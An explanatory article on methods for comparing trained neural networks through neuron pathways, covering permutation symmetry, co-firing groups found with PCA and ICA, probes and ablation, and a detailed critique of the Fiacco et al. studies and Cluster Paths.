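# Comparing trained neural networks by their neuron pathways

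## Neurons, pathways and what it takes to compare two networks

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. It usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same examples end with different weights, but often with nearly the same accuracy. Pathway methods are used to investigate whether two such networks also reach their answers in the same way. These methods identify groups or chains of neurons that run through each network towards its output, then compare them between the two networks.

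In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks labelled between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly on the first guess. These figures don't show whether the networks had learned the same features or four different sets that worked equally well.

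### Why neurons cannot be matched by position

A neuron is one unit of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A whole layer can be written as hˡ = σ(Wˡhˡ⁻¹ + bˡ), where hˡ is the list of activations in layer l, Wˡ holds the weights, bˡ holds the biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes slightly.

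Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that computes XOR, meaning that it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and h2 the values 0, 0, 0, 1, so y is 0, 1, 1, 0. Swapping the two neurons along with their outgoing weights gives y = −2·h1 + h2, and the output stays the same for every possible input. But the first neuron now takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, so comparing the networks by position would show a difference even though they compute the same function with the same neurons.

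The swap works in any hidden layer of any size. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general rule that reordering a layer's neurons, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices and the biases, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. The first layer of the ImageNet networks has 96 channels, which Li and colleagues count as neurons, so it has about 10¹⁵⁰ orderings. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks with different random starts are far apart when their weights are compared directly, but may be close after reordering.

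Reordering neurons cannot make two layers of different widths match. Splitting h2 above into two copies, each with outgoing weight −1, gives a network with three neurons that computes the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten also preserves the function, as does adding a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the activations only through these kinds of duplication, scaling and addition, and their inverses.

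Some methods avoid pairing neurons. They measure how similar a layer's activations are for every two inputs, then compare the resulting tables between networks. Swapping neurons leaves such a table unchanged, but idle neurons change it because every neuron adds its own term, whether or not anything downstream uses it. Theiss and colleagues trained networks on XOR and found six distinct two-neuron solutions in two families. The families agree on the task but compute different functions, and their tables were nearly uncorrelated. (For example, the network above and y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) both solve XOR, but on the input (½, ½) they output 1 and 0 respectively.) They then gave one solution an extra neuron with no outgoing weight, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. The table moved towards that of the opposite family, although the function had not changed. They also found conditions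 under which choosing the solution with the smallest weights rules out such changes, but a trained network need not be that solution.

When two networks have different architectures, even their layers don't correspond. *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways* (Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé, 2019) compares two such networks, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and an attention network that aligns the words of two sentences with each other.

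### One neuron with several functions, one function over many neurons

A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several things with no obvious connection. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores the features as overlapping combinations and each neuron takes part in several. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes, one of which needs only two neurons and two features. If one feature raises both neurons, and the other raises one neuron and lowers the other, the features do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Researchers have recently disputed how common polysemanticity is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued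 that the cat-and-car neuron just detects a pointed V shape. His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that this defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi pointed out that the 90% is also not comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023. The closer comparison is his new estimate for GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a random sample of 500, which Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported. Even if the optimistic figures are right, pairing neurons by main job ignores their side jobs, which may not match.

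Conversely, one function may be spread across many neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons, where 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. No single neuron stands for cat, and removing neuron 1 damages both cat and chair. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) found something similar in real language models. It broke activations in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 down into small combinations of neurons that fire together, and particular combinations recurred across features with related meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce nearly all of its preference for "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and for similar verb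 choices. That is a small part of the model, but still far too many neurons for reading them one by one to be much use, which is the main reason for working with pathways.

### Four things called a pathway

Researchers use "pathway" and its near-synonyms for at least four different objects. A made-up network that detects whether a word is a person's name illustrates the differences. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. A1 and A2 both fire on capital letters, and A3 fires when a title such as "Dr" comes before the word. B1 takes input from A1 and A3 and raises the score for "name". B2 takes input only from A2 and has no connection to the output. B3 takes input from A3 and raises the score a little.

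- A co-firing group is a set of neurons whose activations rise and fall together over a dataset. Here A1, A2 and B2 form one. Neither A2 nor B2 has any effect on the output, and the activations alone give no sign of that.
- A chain has one neuron in each layer, for instance A1 → B1 → output or A3 → B3 → output. Full connections between layers would give nine possible chains here, and every further layer of three neurons would triple the number.
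- A subnetwork is the part that remains after one switches the rest off. Keep A1, A3 and B1, set the others to zero, and see whether the network still labels the words correctly.
- A circuit consists of connections as well as neurons: A1 → B1, A3 → B1 and B1 → output. It counts as a circuit because interventions or attribution scores single it out. Changing A1's activation can change the label, and changing A2's cannot.

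A1 belongs to all four. But two networks could have the same co-firing group while only one of them connects B2 to the output, so whether they share a pathway may depend on which definition of "pathway" is used.

### Extracting, matching and scoring

Comparing two networks by their pathways requires extracting the pathways from each network, matching the two sets, and scoring what they share. Matching is the hardest step. Pathways can be matched by their position in the network, by their behaviour on the same inputs, or by reference to an outside vocabulary of known features.

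Matching neurons by position takes the least work. It makes sense when two networks share a history, for example when one is a copy of the other that was trained further on new data. The two-neuron swap rules it out for networks with separate random starts.

Matching neurons by behaviour means running both networks on the same inputs and looking for neurons that respond alike. Li and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations over the ImageNet validation set and computed the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the same layer of another. When they paired each neuron with its best match, the correlations in the first layer ranged from near 1 down to about 0.3, so some features had near-perfect counterparts and others had none. Forcing a one-to-one pairing often made the poor matches much worse. They suggest this is because one network might use six neurons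 to cover human faces where the other uses five, which leaves the sixth to be paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found less similarity than Li and colleagues did, with almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learning similar representations in two networks. Part of the gap may come from the criterion, since Li and colleagues ranked the best available partners, whereas the 2018 work counted only matches within a set tolerance. How much two networks share can therefore be stated only relative to a chosen threshold. Neurons can also be matched by their weights if the two networks have layers of the same shape. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) uses both methods, looking for the reordering of neurons that brings either the weights or the activations of two networks closest together.

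An outside vocabulary is a list of properties that people already know how to label, such as "this word names an organisation". One describes each network's pathways in those terms and compares the descriptions. Fiacco and colleagues chose this method because it doesn't require matching individual neurons between networks, so it works however much the architectures differ. However, it cannot identify a feature as shared or different if that feature is missing from the list, even if both networks rely on it heavily.

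Four tools recur in all of this.

Ablation means replacing an activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the neuron's average over a dataset, and measuring how the output changes. Zero is simpler but may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Arora and colleagues use the average in their main tests. Ablating everything outside a circuit measures the circuit's faithfulness. If the right verb leads by 5 points in the whole network, by 1 when everything is ablated, and by 4 when only the circuit is left intact, the faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

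Patching replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, the phrase "The parents" calls for the verb "are". If a language model's preference for "are" drops when one neuron is given the activation it had on "The parent", that neuron carried information the model was using about whether the noun was singular or plural.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a known property from activations. High accuracy means that the property can be computed from a weighted sum of the activations, but the network may not use that information. For example, a probe on the idle neuron A2 would detect capital letters well.

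Jaccard overlap is the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union, so {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} have an overlap of 2/5. Across two networks, it is meaningful only after the matching step has given corresponding neurons the same labels. It must also be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which in a layer of 1,000 neurons is about 0.33 for two random halves and 0.05 for two random tenths.

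### What each kind of evidence could show

Correlation is the weakest evidence. It can show that neurons in two networks respond to the same things, or that a pathway's activity correlates with a known feature, but not whether either network uses those neurons or pathways.

Attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to a particular output, usually from gradients. The estimate depends on the method. Arora and colleagues scored the same neurons with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a range of activation values, and with RelP, which takes one gradient through a linear stand-in for the network. RelP generally found smaller circuits for the same behaviour. The researchers therefore evaluated the selected neurons by ablation in the original model.

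Ablation and patching can show that a part of a network matters causally for the inputs and replacement values tested, but they do not settle whether two networks work alike. In the two-neuron XOR network, ablating h2 to zero changes the output on (1,1) from 0 to 2. The three-neuron version computes the same function with two copies of h2, and ablating one copy changes the output only to 1. A researcher who matched h2 with a single copy would conclude that it matters half as much in the wider network.

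Known ground truth provides the strongest check because it lets us test the comparison method itself. If a network is small enough to write down, or was built to follow a given algorithm, we can know what it shares with another. For example, a method that finds a difference between the XOR network and its swapped twin is wrong. Nobody has such an answer for large language models.

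## The 2019 method of comparing groups of neurons that fire together

The method of Fiacco and colleagues analyzes trained networks without changing them. The researcher supplies a set of inputs, labels showing which known features each input has, and a "metric of interest", which is one number per input that the researcher wants to explain. The metric could be the class the network predicts, or 1 for inputs on which two networks disagree and 0 for the rest. The method extracts groups of neurons that fire together from each network, correlates their activity with the metric, and uses linear probes to find which known features the groups resemble.

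### Finding the groups

The method starts with an activation matrix, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The researcher chooses which neurons to include, from a single layer up to the whole network.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then identifies columns that vary together. It first subtracts each neuron's average from its column, giving a centred matrix X. It finds the list of neuron weights w₁, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the weighted sum Xw₁ vary as much as possible across the inputs. It finds w₂ by the same rule among the lists perpendicular to w₁, and so on. Fiacco and colleagues treat each of these components as one co-firing group. A neuron's weight in a component is its loading, and the weighted sum on a given input is the group's score, which measures how active the group is on that input. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance,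 and the researcher keeps the largest components until their shares add up to a chosen total. Fiacco and colleagues chose about 75%, which they describe as arbitrary.

Take three neurons and four inputs:

```
          A   B   C
input 1   1   2   0
input 2   1   2   1
input 3   0   0   0
input 4   0   0   1
```

B is always twice A, and C is uncorrelated with both. After centring, the squared activations add up to 1 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, a total of 6. A and B form one component, with loadings of 0.45 and 0.89, that accounts for 5/6 (83%) of the variance. C forms its own component, which accounts for the remaining 17%.

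In practice, nearly every neuron has some loading on every component, so deciding which neurons belong to a group requires a cut-off, which the paper doesn't give. PCA also can't separate components that have equal variance. If B were missing from the table, A and C would each account for half of the variance, and two components that each mixed A with C would fit just as well as separate components for A and C.

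### Linking the groups to known features

For each known feature, Fiacco and colleagues train a logistic regression on all the selected neurons at once. This probe yields an F1 score and one weight per neuron. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged inputs that have the feature and R is the share of inputs with the feature that the probe flags.

They then rank the neurons by their loadings in a group and by their weights in a probe, and compute Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the example, a probe for a feature present on inputs 1 and 2 would weight A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:0, so its ρ with the larger group is 1. A probe for a feature present on inputs 2 and 4 would put all its weight on C, so its ρ is −0.87 with the larger group and 1 with C's own group.

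Each network gets a probe score and a best-matching group for every feature on the shared list, such as "contains a capital letter". The researcher can therefore compare networks with different architectures feature by feature, even though group 12 in one network has no relation to group 12 in another.

A low ρ is hard to interpret, however, because a group and a probe can rank neurons differently while tracking the same feature. Suppose neuron P carries a feature plus some noise, and neuron Q carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts Q from P, which gives Q a large negative weight even though Q contains no information about the feature. A group of the neurons that carry the feature would leave Q out.

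### Variance and influence

If the example network's output equals C, the group with 83% of the variance explains none of the output, and the group with 17% explains all of it. A researcher could discover this by correlating each group's score with the metric of interest, but only for the groups they kept. A 75% cut-off would keep the group of A and B and discard C, the neuron that determines the output.

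Variance also depends on scale. Fiacco and colleagues ran PCA with the scikit-learn software library's default settings, which centre each neuron's activations but do not rescale them. Scaling C up tenfold without changing the output would therefore raise C's share of the variance from 17% to 95%.

In trained networks, too, a feature's share of the variance can differ from its influence on the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to output two features of a string of 32 binary inputs separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both with perfect accuracy on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer just before the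 output. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, while the hard feature appeared in later components. Someone who looked only at the leading components would think the network computed one feature instead of two.

The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard feature first, although the easy feature still dominated. Two networks that behave the same could therefore have different leading groups just because they learned the features in a different order.

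Correlation with the output doesn't establish influence on it either, because a neuron that has no effect on the output can fire together with one that does. Fiacco and colleagues did not switch off any neurons to check.

### Two networks for textual entailment

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether a sentence (the hypothesis) is true, false or undetermined given another sentence (the premise). Fiacco and colleagues trained two networks for it on MultiNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs from several genres. One was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The other was the decomposable attention model, which aligns words between the two sentences, compares them and adds up the results. The attention model had an F1 of 72.8 on the development set, and the BiLSTM had 57.4. The metric of interest was the class of each sentence pair.

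The known features came from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, for which Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) generated sentence pairs that each pose a particular difficulty, such as antonyms or negation. Fiacco and colleagues pooled these pairs and labelled each with one of nine categories.

The attention model needed 15 groups to account for 76.9% of the variance, while the BiLSTM needed 175 to account for 76.5%. Three of the attention model's groups had correlations above 0.25 with the metric. Fourteen of the BiLSTM's groups correlated with it, but none above 0.2. Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the attention model's representation is more coherent and its individual groups are more informative about its predictions. The table gives their probe scores and the ρ of the best-matching group for each category.

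| Category | Probe F1, attention | Probe F1, BiLSTM | Best ρ, attention | Best ρ, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Length difference | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Negation | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Numbers | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Word overlap | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Content-word swap | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Function-word swap | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
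| Keyboard swap | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Spelling swap | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Sentence length may account for part of the large difference between 15 and 175 groups. The attention model adds up one vector per word. If the entries of those vectors are mostly positive, as they are after a ReLU, a long sentence raises almost every neuron at once, which puts a lot of variance into a single component. An LSTM's activations always lie between −1 and 1, so length can't inflate them in the same way. The attention model's largest group is also its best match for the length category, which fits this explanation, though a ρ of 0.10 is weak support. Dividing each sum by the number of words before running PCA would be a simple test.

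The BiLSTM may also have been badly trained. Its F1 score of 57.4 is low compared with the roughly 70% accuracy of a BiLSTM that Naik and colleagues tested on the MultiNLI development set, although F1 and accuracy are different measures. Fiacco and colleagues say they did not tune their networks, and they report only one of each kind, so readers cannot use the group counts or the probe scores to separate the effect of the architecture from that of a poor training run.

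The probes differ most on antonyms, scoring 0.93 for the attention model and 0.38 for the BiLSTM. Fiacco and colleagues suggest that the attention model may store more information about word meaning, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Naik and colleagues made each pair by replacing one word of a sentence with its antonym ("I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story"), so a probe could identify this category by detecting that the two sentences are almost identical. That is easy to detect from the output of a network that aligns the sentences' words. A BiLSTM encodes each sentence separately, and no linear probe can test in general whether two separate encodings match. Even with only one binary neuron per sentence, testing whether the two neurons agree means computing the opposite of XOR, which no weighted sum of two neurons can do. The 0.38 may therefore come from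 the type of probe as much as from anything the BiLSTM failed to learn.

Most of the other high scores have similarly shallow explanations. For the negation category, Naik and colleagues appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. For word overlap they appended "and true is true", and for length difference they added that phrase to the premise five times. The number category uses sentences from algebra problems, which look different from the rest of MultiNLI. Probes could recognise all of these even if the network did no reasoning about negation or quantities. The remaining four categories appear to be types of misspelling, since Naik and colleagues' only other test was for spelling errors. If so, the gap on content-word swaps, which Fiacco and colleagues also connect to word meaning, is about misspelled words.

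A network may also contain the information a probe detects and still get the answer wrong. On the antonym pairs, where the right label is nearly always "contradiction", Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM was right 13.2% of the time on one half of the test and 9.8% on the other. Random guessing would give 33%. They also found that high word overlap often led their best model to predict entailment wrongly, so a network could detect near-identical sentences perfectly and use that to give the wrong label.

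In their abstract, Fiacco and colleagues define their groups as cutting across a network's layers. The entailment groups don't, because the analysis used only the representations just before classification. They may still help in comparing how the two networks represent a fully processed sentence pair, but they can't be used to trace a route from input to output.

The probes in this case study worked well, but the best rank correlation for any category was 0.29, and Fiacco and colleagues conclude that the groups do not correspond strongly to any of the tested features. They think the information in the probes is probably a by-product of some other function that the networks compute. They suggest that the networks may be "cheating" by exploiting regularities in the dataset that its creators did not intend. This is plausible given what other researchers had found about entailment datasets by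 then, but weak matches with nine categories don't identify the other function. The noise example above also shows that ρ can be low even when a group does track a feature.

### Two networks for named entities

Named entity recognition means labelling each word in a text as part of the name of a person, organisation, location or other entity, or as none of these. Both of Fiacco and colleagues' networks follow the design in Ma and Hovy's *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (2016). A character encoder turns each word's spelling into a list of numbers, which the network joins to the word's embedding, a second list that represents the word as a whole. A BiLSTM reads the resulting sequence, and a final layer picks the most probable sequence of labels. One network encodes characters with a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the spelling, and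 the other uses a second BiLSTM. On the development set, the CNN version had an F1 of 94.4 and the BiLSTM version had 83.7.

This time the selected neurons came from the character encoder, the word embeddings and the sentence-level BiLSTM, so a group could include neurons from different layers. In the CNN version, 40 groups accounted for 74.5% of the variance, and in the BiLSTM version, 35 groups accounted for 75.1%. The metric of interest was whether the two networks gave different answers for a word.

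The feature list contained 50 surface properties of words, such as capital letters, hyphens and parts of speech. Probes had an F1 above 0.90 for 13 of them, and the networks barely differed on those. "Contains a capital" scored 0.98 in both, and "is a number" scored 1.00 and 0.99. Some of the weaker probes differed more. Plural nouns scored 0.24 in the CNN version and 0.41 in the BiLSTM version, and personal pronouns scored 0.44 and 0.62. In both networks, most of the groups that correlated with disagreements did not match the surface features. Fiacco and colleagues infer that both networks learned the features and that something else causes the disagreements.

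The second half of that inference is more secure than the first. The probes had access to the word embeddings, the network's input, so a probe could learn many parts of speech directly from them, even if the later layers never used that information. Simple properties can also pass through an untrained network. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature from the last hidden layer of one with at least 98% accuracy. Fiacco and colleagues don't report probing an untrained network, which would have given a baseline.

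One group in the CNN version contained neurons from both the character CNN and the LSTMs, and it is the only group they describe as spanning several layers. It usually fired on words with capital letters, but also on "van" and "de", which appear in lower case in some surnames. They take this as a sign that the network had memorised these exceptions to the rule that names have capitals. They found no such group in the BiLSTM version.

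But the group might just track whether a word is part of a name. It would then fire on most capitalised words and also on the "van" in a surname. It wouldn't need a memorised list to do this, because the sentence-level LSTMs take in the neighbouring words. Checking whether the group also fires on "a white van" would help to decide between these explanations. The paper's matching step did not pick out this group. Fiacco and colleagues describe it as a high-variance group, but the groups that best matched "contains a capital", "is in title case" and "is in upper case" were among the ten smallest of the 40. They presumably found it by looking at the words that activated it, which may be the more useful way to read a group.

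The comparison may also not be about character encoders at all. Ma and Hovy reported a development F1 of 94.74 for the CNN design, close to Fiacco and colleagues' 94.4, and 91.57 for a plain BiLSTM with no character encoder. Fiacco and colleagues' BiLSTM version scored well below both, at 83.7, so it was probably weak for some reason other than its character encoder, and many of the disagreements may just be its mistakes.

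### Significance when choosing the best of many groups

Fiacco and colleagues report p < 0.001 for every rank correlation, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero less than once in a thousand tries. The lowest correlations in the named-entity results are 0.04. Across n neurons, unrelated rankings give correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), and p < 0.001 requires a correlation about 3.29 standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.04 meets that threshold only if n is at least (3.29/0.04)², or about 6,800.

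The paper doesn't give the number of neurons, but Ma and Hovy's design has 530: 30 character filters, 100 embedding dimensions and two LSTMs with 200 units each. With that many, a correlation would have to reach about 0.14, and only two of the 24 that Fiacco and colleagues list for the CNN version do.

Each value in the results is also the best among all of a network's groups, and the p-values apparently aren't adjusted for that. If all the groups were unrelated to a feature, the chance of at least one passing the 0.001 threshold would be about 4% with 40 groups and 16% with 175. With 530 neurons, the best of 40 unrelated groups would typically have a correlation of about 0.10, which is also the median of the 24 values for the CNN version.

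Even so, the correlations may not all be noise. With only 530 neurons, chance alone would almost always give the best of 40 groups a correlation above 0.04. So either the networks had thousands of neurons, or the calculation used something other than one value per neuron. If they had thousands, most of the correlations are real but small. Even at 0.29, the order of the neurons in the group accounts for only about 8% of the variation in their order in the probe.

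Selection is a bigger problem when comparing the two entailment networks. If they had the same number of neurons, the best of 175 unrelated groups would have a correlation about 1.4 times as high as the best of 15, so chance favors the BiLSTM's column in the table. Fiacco and colleagues also report p < 0.05 for the 14 BiLSTM groups that correlated with the metric, but about nine of 175 unrelated groups would pass that threshold by chance.

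*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily such results can arise. Principal components were computed from the activations of BERT, a widely used language model, with random weights, on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components still correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the sentence was positive, and a simple probe also did better than expected for a network that had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. For probes, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and measuring how much better the trained network does. Both checks would be easy to apply to the 2019 method.

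### Later models and Cluster Paths

All four networks date from the LSTM era, before transformers became the standard design for language models, so the paper's findings may not hold for current models. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for co-firing groups in large language models using independent component analysis (ICA), a standard tool for finding brain networks in scans, instead of PCA. ICA looks for components that are statistically independent, which is stricter than PCA's requirement that they be uncorrelated, and it can separate A and C in the example even without B. *FNF* (2026) uses ICA to compare models, judging whether two belong to the same family by how similar their groups' activity is. This may reveal a shared origin, but it doesn't show what the groups do.

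In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group inputs instead of neurons. They record a chosen layer's activations on many inputs and sort the inputs into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres among the data and assigns each input to the nearest one. They repeat this for several layers. A new input then gets a path such as 2→5→1, meaning it was closest to centre 2 in the first of these layers, centre 5 in the next and centre 1 in the last. Like a chain, a cluster path has one item per layer, but each item is a typical state of the whole layer instead of a single neuron.

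Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested the method on a network trained to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, using a known shortcut. In 90% of the training images, they put a red patch on cats and a blue patch on dogs. The network was right 96.5% of the time when the patches followed this pattern and 54% when the colours were random, so it relied on the patches. One path contained 4,578 images, nearly all dogs with blue patches. It also contained 52 cats, at least 50 of which must have had a blue patch, since only two images on the path had a red one. These cats are the most informative cases because their path matched their patch colour rather than their animal. The researchers also report a purity score, the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path, of 0.96 for the normal images and 0.54 for the altered ones. These scores add little because they are almost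 identical to the network's accuracy.

To measure how much of a network's behaviour the paths capture, Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a separate classifier, a random forest, to predict the network's answer from the path alone. They call the rate of agreement decision-alignment faithfulness. This is a weaker test than circuit faithfulness because it removes nothing from the network. For a network that sorts photographs of faces into five hair types, clusters from the final layer alone gave 71% agreement, and adding three earlier layers raised it to 81%. Increasing the number of final-layer clusters from 5 to 10 gave 88%, and agreement levelled off at about 90% with 15. The final layer consists of the five scores from which the network picks its answer, so the 71% mostly reflects how much information is lost by reducing those scores to five clusters. The earlier layers alone gave 78%, which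 is better evidence that the paths capture something about the intermediate processing.

Stability is the share of layers in which an image stays in the same cluster after a small change. It was at least 97% with mild random noise and fell to 90% with more noise, while the network's accuracy was 93%. Shifting the images by up to 5% of their width and height lowered stability to 80.6%, with accuracy at 91.1%. Accuracy without any change is listed as 100%, although the network was right on only about 87% of test images, so accuracy here seems to mean agreement with the network's original answers. Two copies of an image can therefore take different paths to the same answer, so a difference between paths does not by itself show a difference in behaviour. Some of the path changes could also be artefacts of clustering, because an image near the border between two clusters can switch sides when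 its activations change only slightly.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They clustered four of its layers, using 20 clusters in each of the first three and 100 in the last. That allows 800,000 paths, but only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images.

Unlike the 2019 method, Cluster Paths follows an input through the layers in order and measures how well the paths predict the output and how stable they are. It also needs no feature list to extract the paths, though someone still has to interpret the images on them. The problem of variance and influence remains because k-means uses ordinary distances between activations, which neurons with large variance dominate. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as correlational and do not test the effect of changing the activations.

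The 2019 paper also studies one network at a time. The cluster numbers are arbitrary, so 2→5→1 in one network has no connection to 2→5→1 in another. But each cluster is also a set of images, so one could run the same images through two networks and compute the Jaccard overlap between their clusters without matching any neurons. The instability under small shifts suggests first checking how much a single network's clusters change between runs of k-means. A 2023 study of essay-scoring networks also avoids matching neurons, by factoring the activations of both networks together.

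## Factoring two networks together to find shared groups

The 2019 method extracts groups from each network separately, so it can compare them only through a list of known features. *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics* (Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé, 2023) added a step that analyses the groups of two networks together and sorts the results into groups that belong to network A, network B or both.

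### Reducing the activations twice

The first reduction extracts co-firing groups from each network, as before, using the same inputs for both. The two tables of group scores therefore have the same rows, so the researcher can put them side by side and apply a second reduction to the combined table. The components of this reduction are joint groups.

Suppose network A has one co-firing group that tracks essay length and another that tracks spelling errors, while network B has one for length and one for quotations. The two length groups rise and fall together, so they load on the same joint group, which counts as shared. The spelling group gets its own joint group, which belongs only to A, and the quotation group gets one that belongs only to B. Whether a joint group is shared or belongs to one network depends on which loadings count as high, and neither this paper nor the 2019 one gives a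 cut-off.

Fiacco and colleagues also replaced PCA with ICA, because uncorrelated components may still depend on each other. Take essays that are long or short (L = 1 or −1) and well or badly spelled (S = 1 or −1), with all four combinations equally common. One neuron computes L + S and another computes L − S:

```
 L   S   L+S  L-S
 1   1    2    0
 1  -1    0    2
-1   1    0   -2
-1  -1   -2    0
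```

The two neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA may return them unchanged. But they aren't independent, because whenever the first is 2 or −2, the second is 0. ICA instead finds L, half the sum of the neurons, and S, half their difference.

This works only if the underlying features are independent over the chosen inputs and at most one of them has a bell-shaped distribution. Long essays tend to have more paragraphs, so ICA won't necessarily separate length and paragraph count into different components. Fiacco and colleagues therefore also run ICA on the known features, one type at a time, and compare the joint groups with the resulting feature groups instead of with single features.

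### Four essay scorers

The four networks were Longformers, transformers designed for long documents. Fiacco and colleagues trained each one to score a different trait of school essays: organization, main idea, support (evidence and development) or language. The dataset had more than 50,000 essays on 95 writing prompts, with scores from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with human raters using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises a two-point error four times as much as a one-point error. On prompts held out of training, kappa ranged from 0.784 for main idea to 0.839 for language.

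They recorded activations at the "classify" token, a special position that networks of this kind use to summarise a text. For each reduction, they kept as many components as PCA needed to account for 95% of the variance. They counted a joint group as important if it had a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 with either network's scores or errors, or with the difference between the networks. They counted it as aligned if its correlation with at least one feature group passed the same threshold. The features included essay statistics, word lists, the prompt, the school's demographics and rhetorical relations such as contrast or evidence.

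The table gives the number of joint groups that passed both tests. The last column is a separate calculation of how often a group unrelated to any feature would pass the alignment test by chance.

| A and B | Essays | Components in A, B | Only A | Only B | Both | Chance alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization, main idea | 407 | 119, 55 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Organization, language | 275 | 96, 66 | 11 | 0 | 18 | 7% |
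| Organization, support | 144 | 66, 36 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 64% |
| Language, main idea | 341 | 78, 55 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 2% |
| Language, support | 72 | 34, 28 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 97% |
| Support, main idea | 260 | 45, 49 | 2 | 2 | 21 | 10% |

The organization network has many groups that its partners lack, while almost all of its partners' groups are shared with it. Fiacco and colleagues infer that scoring organization is more intricate and requires additional features. The feature types offer some support for this, since rhetorical relations made up 41% of the feature groups aligned with the organization network, against 23% for the main idea network. But the organization network also contributed more components to each comparison, up to 119 against 55, and a network with more components will have more left over after matching. The 95% rule keeps more components when a network's variance is spread more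 evenly, which doesn't necessarily mean that its task is more complicated. The count also depends on the sample, as the same organization network had 119 components with 407 essays and only 66 with 144.

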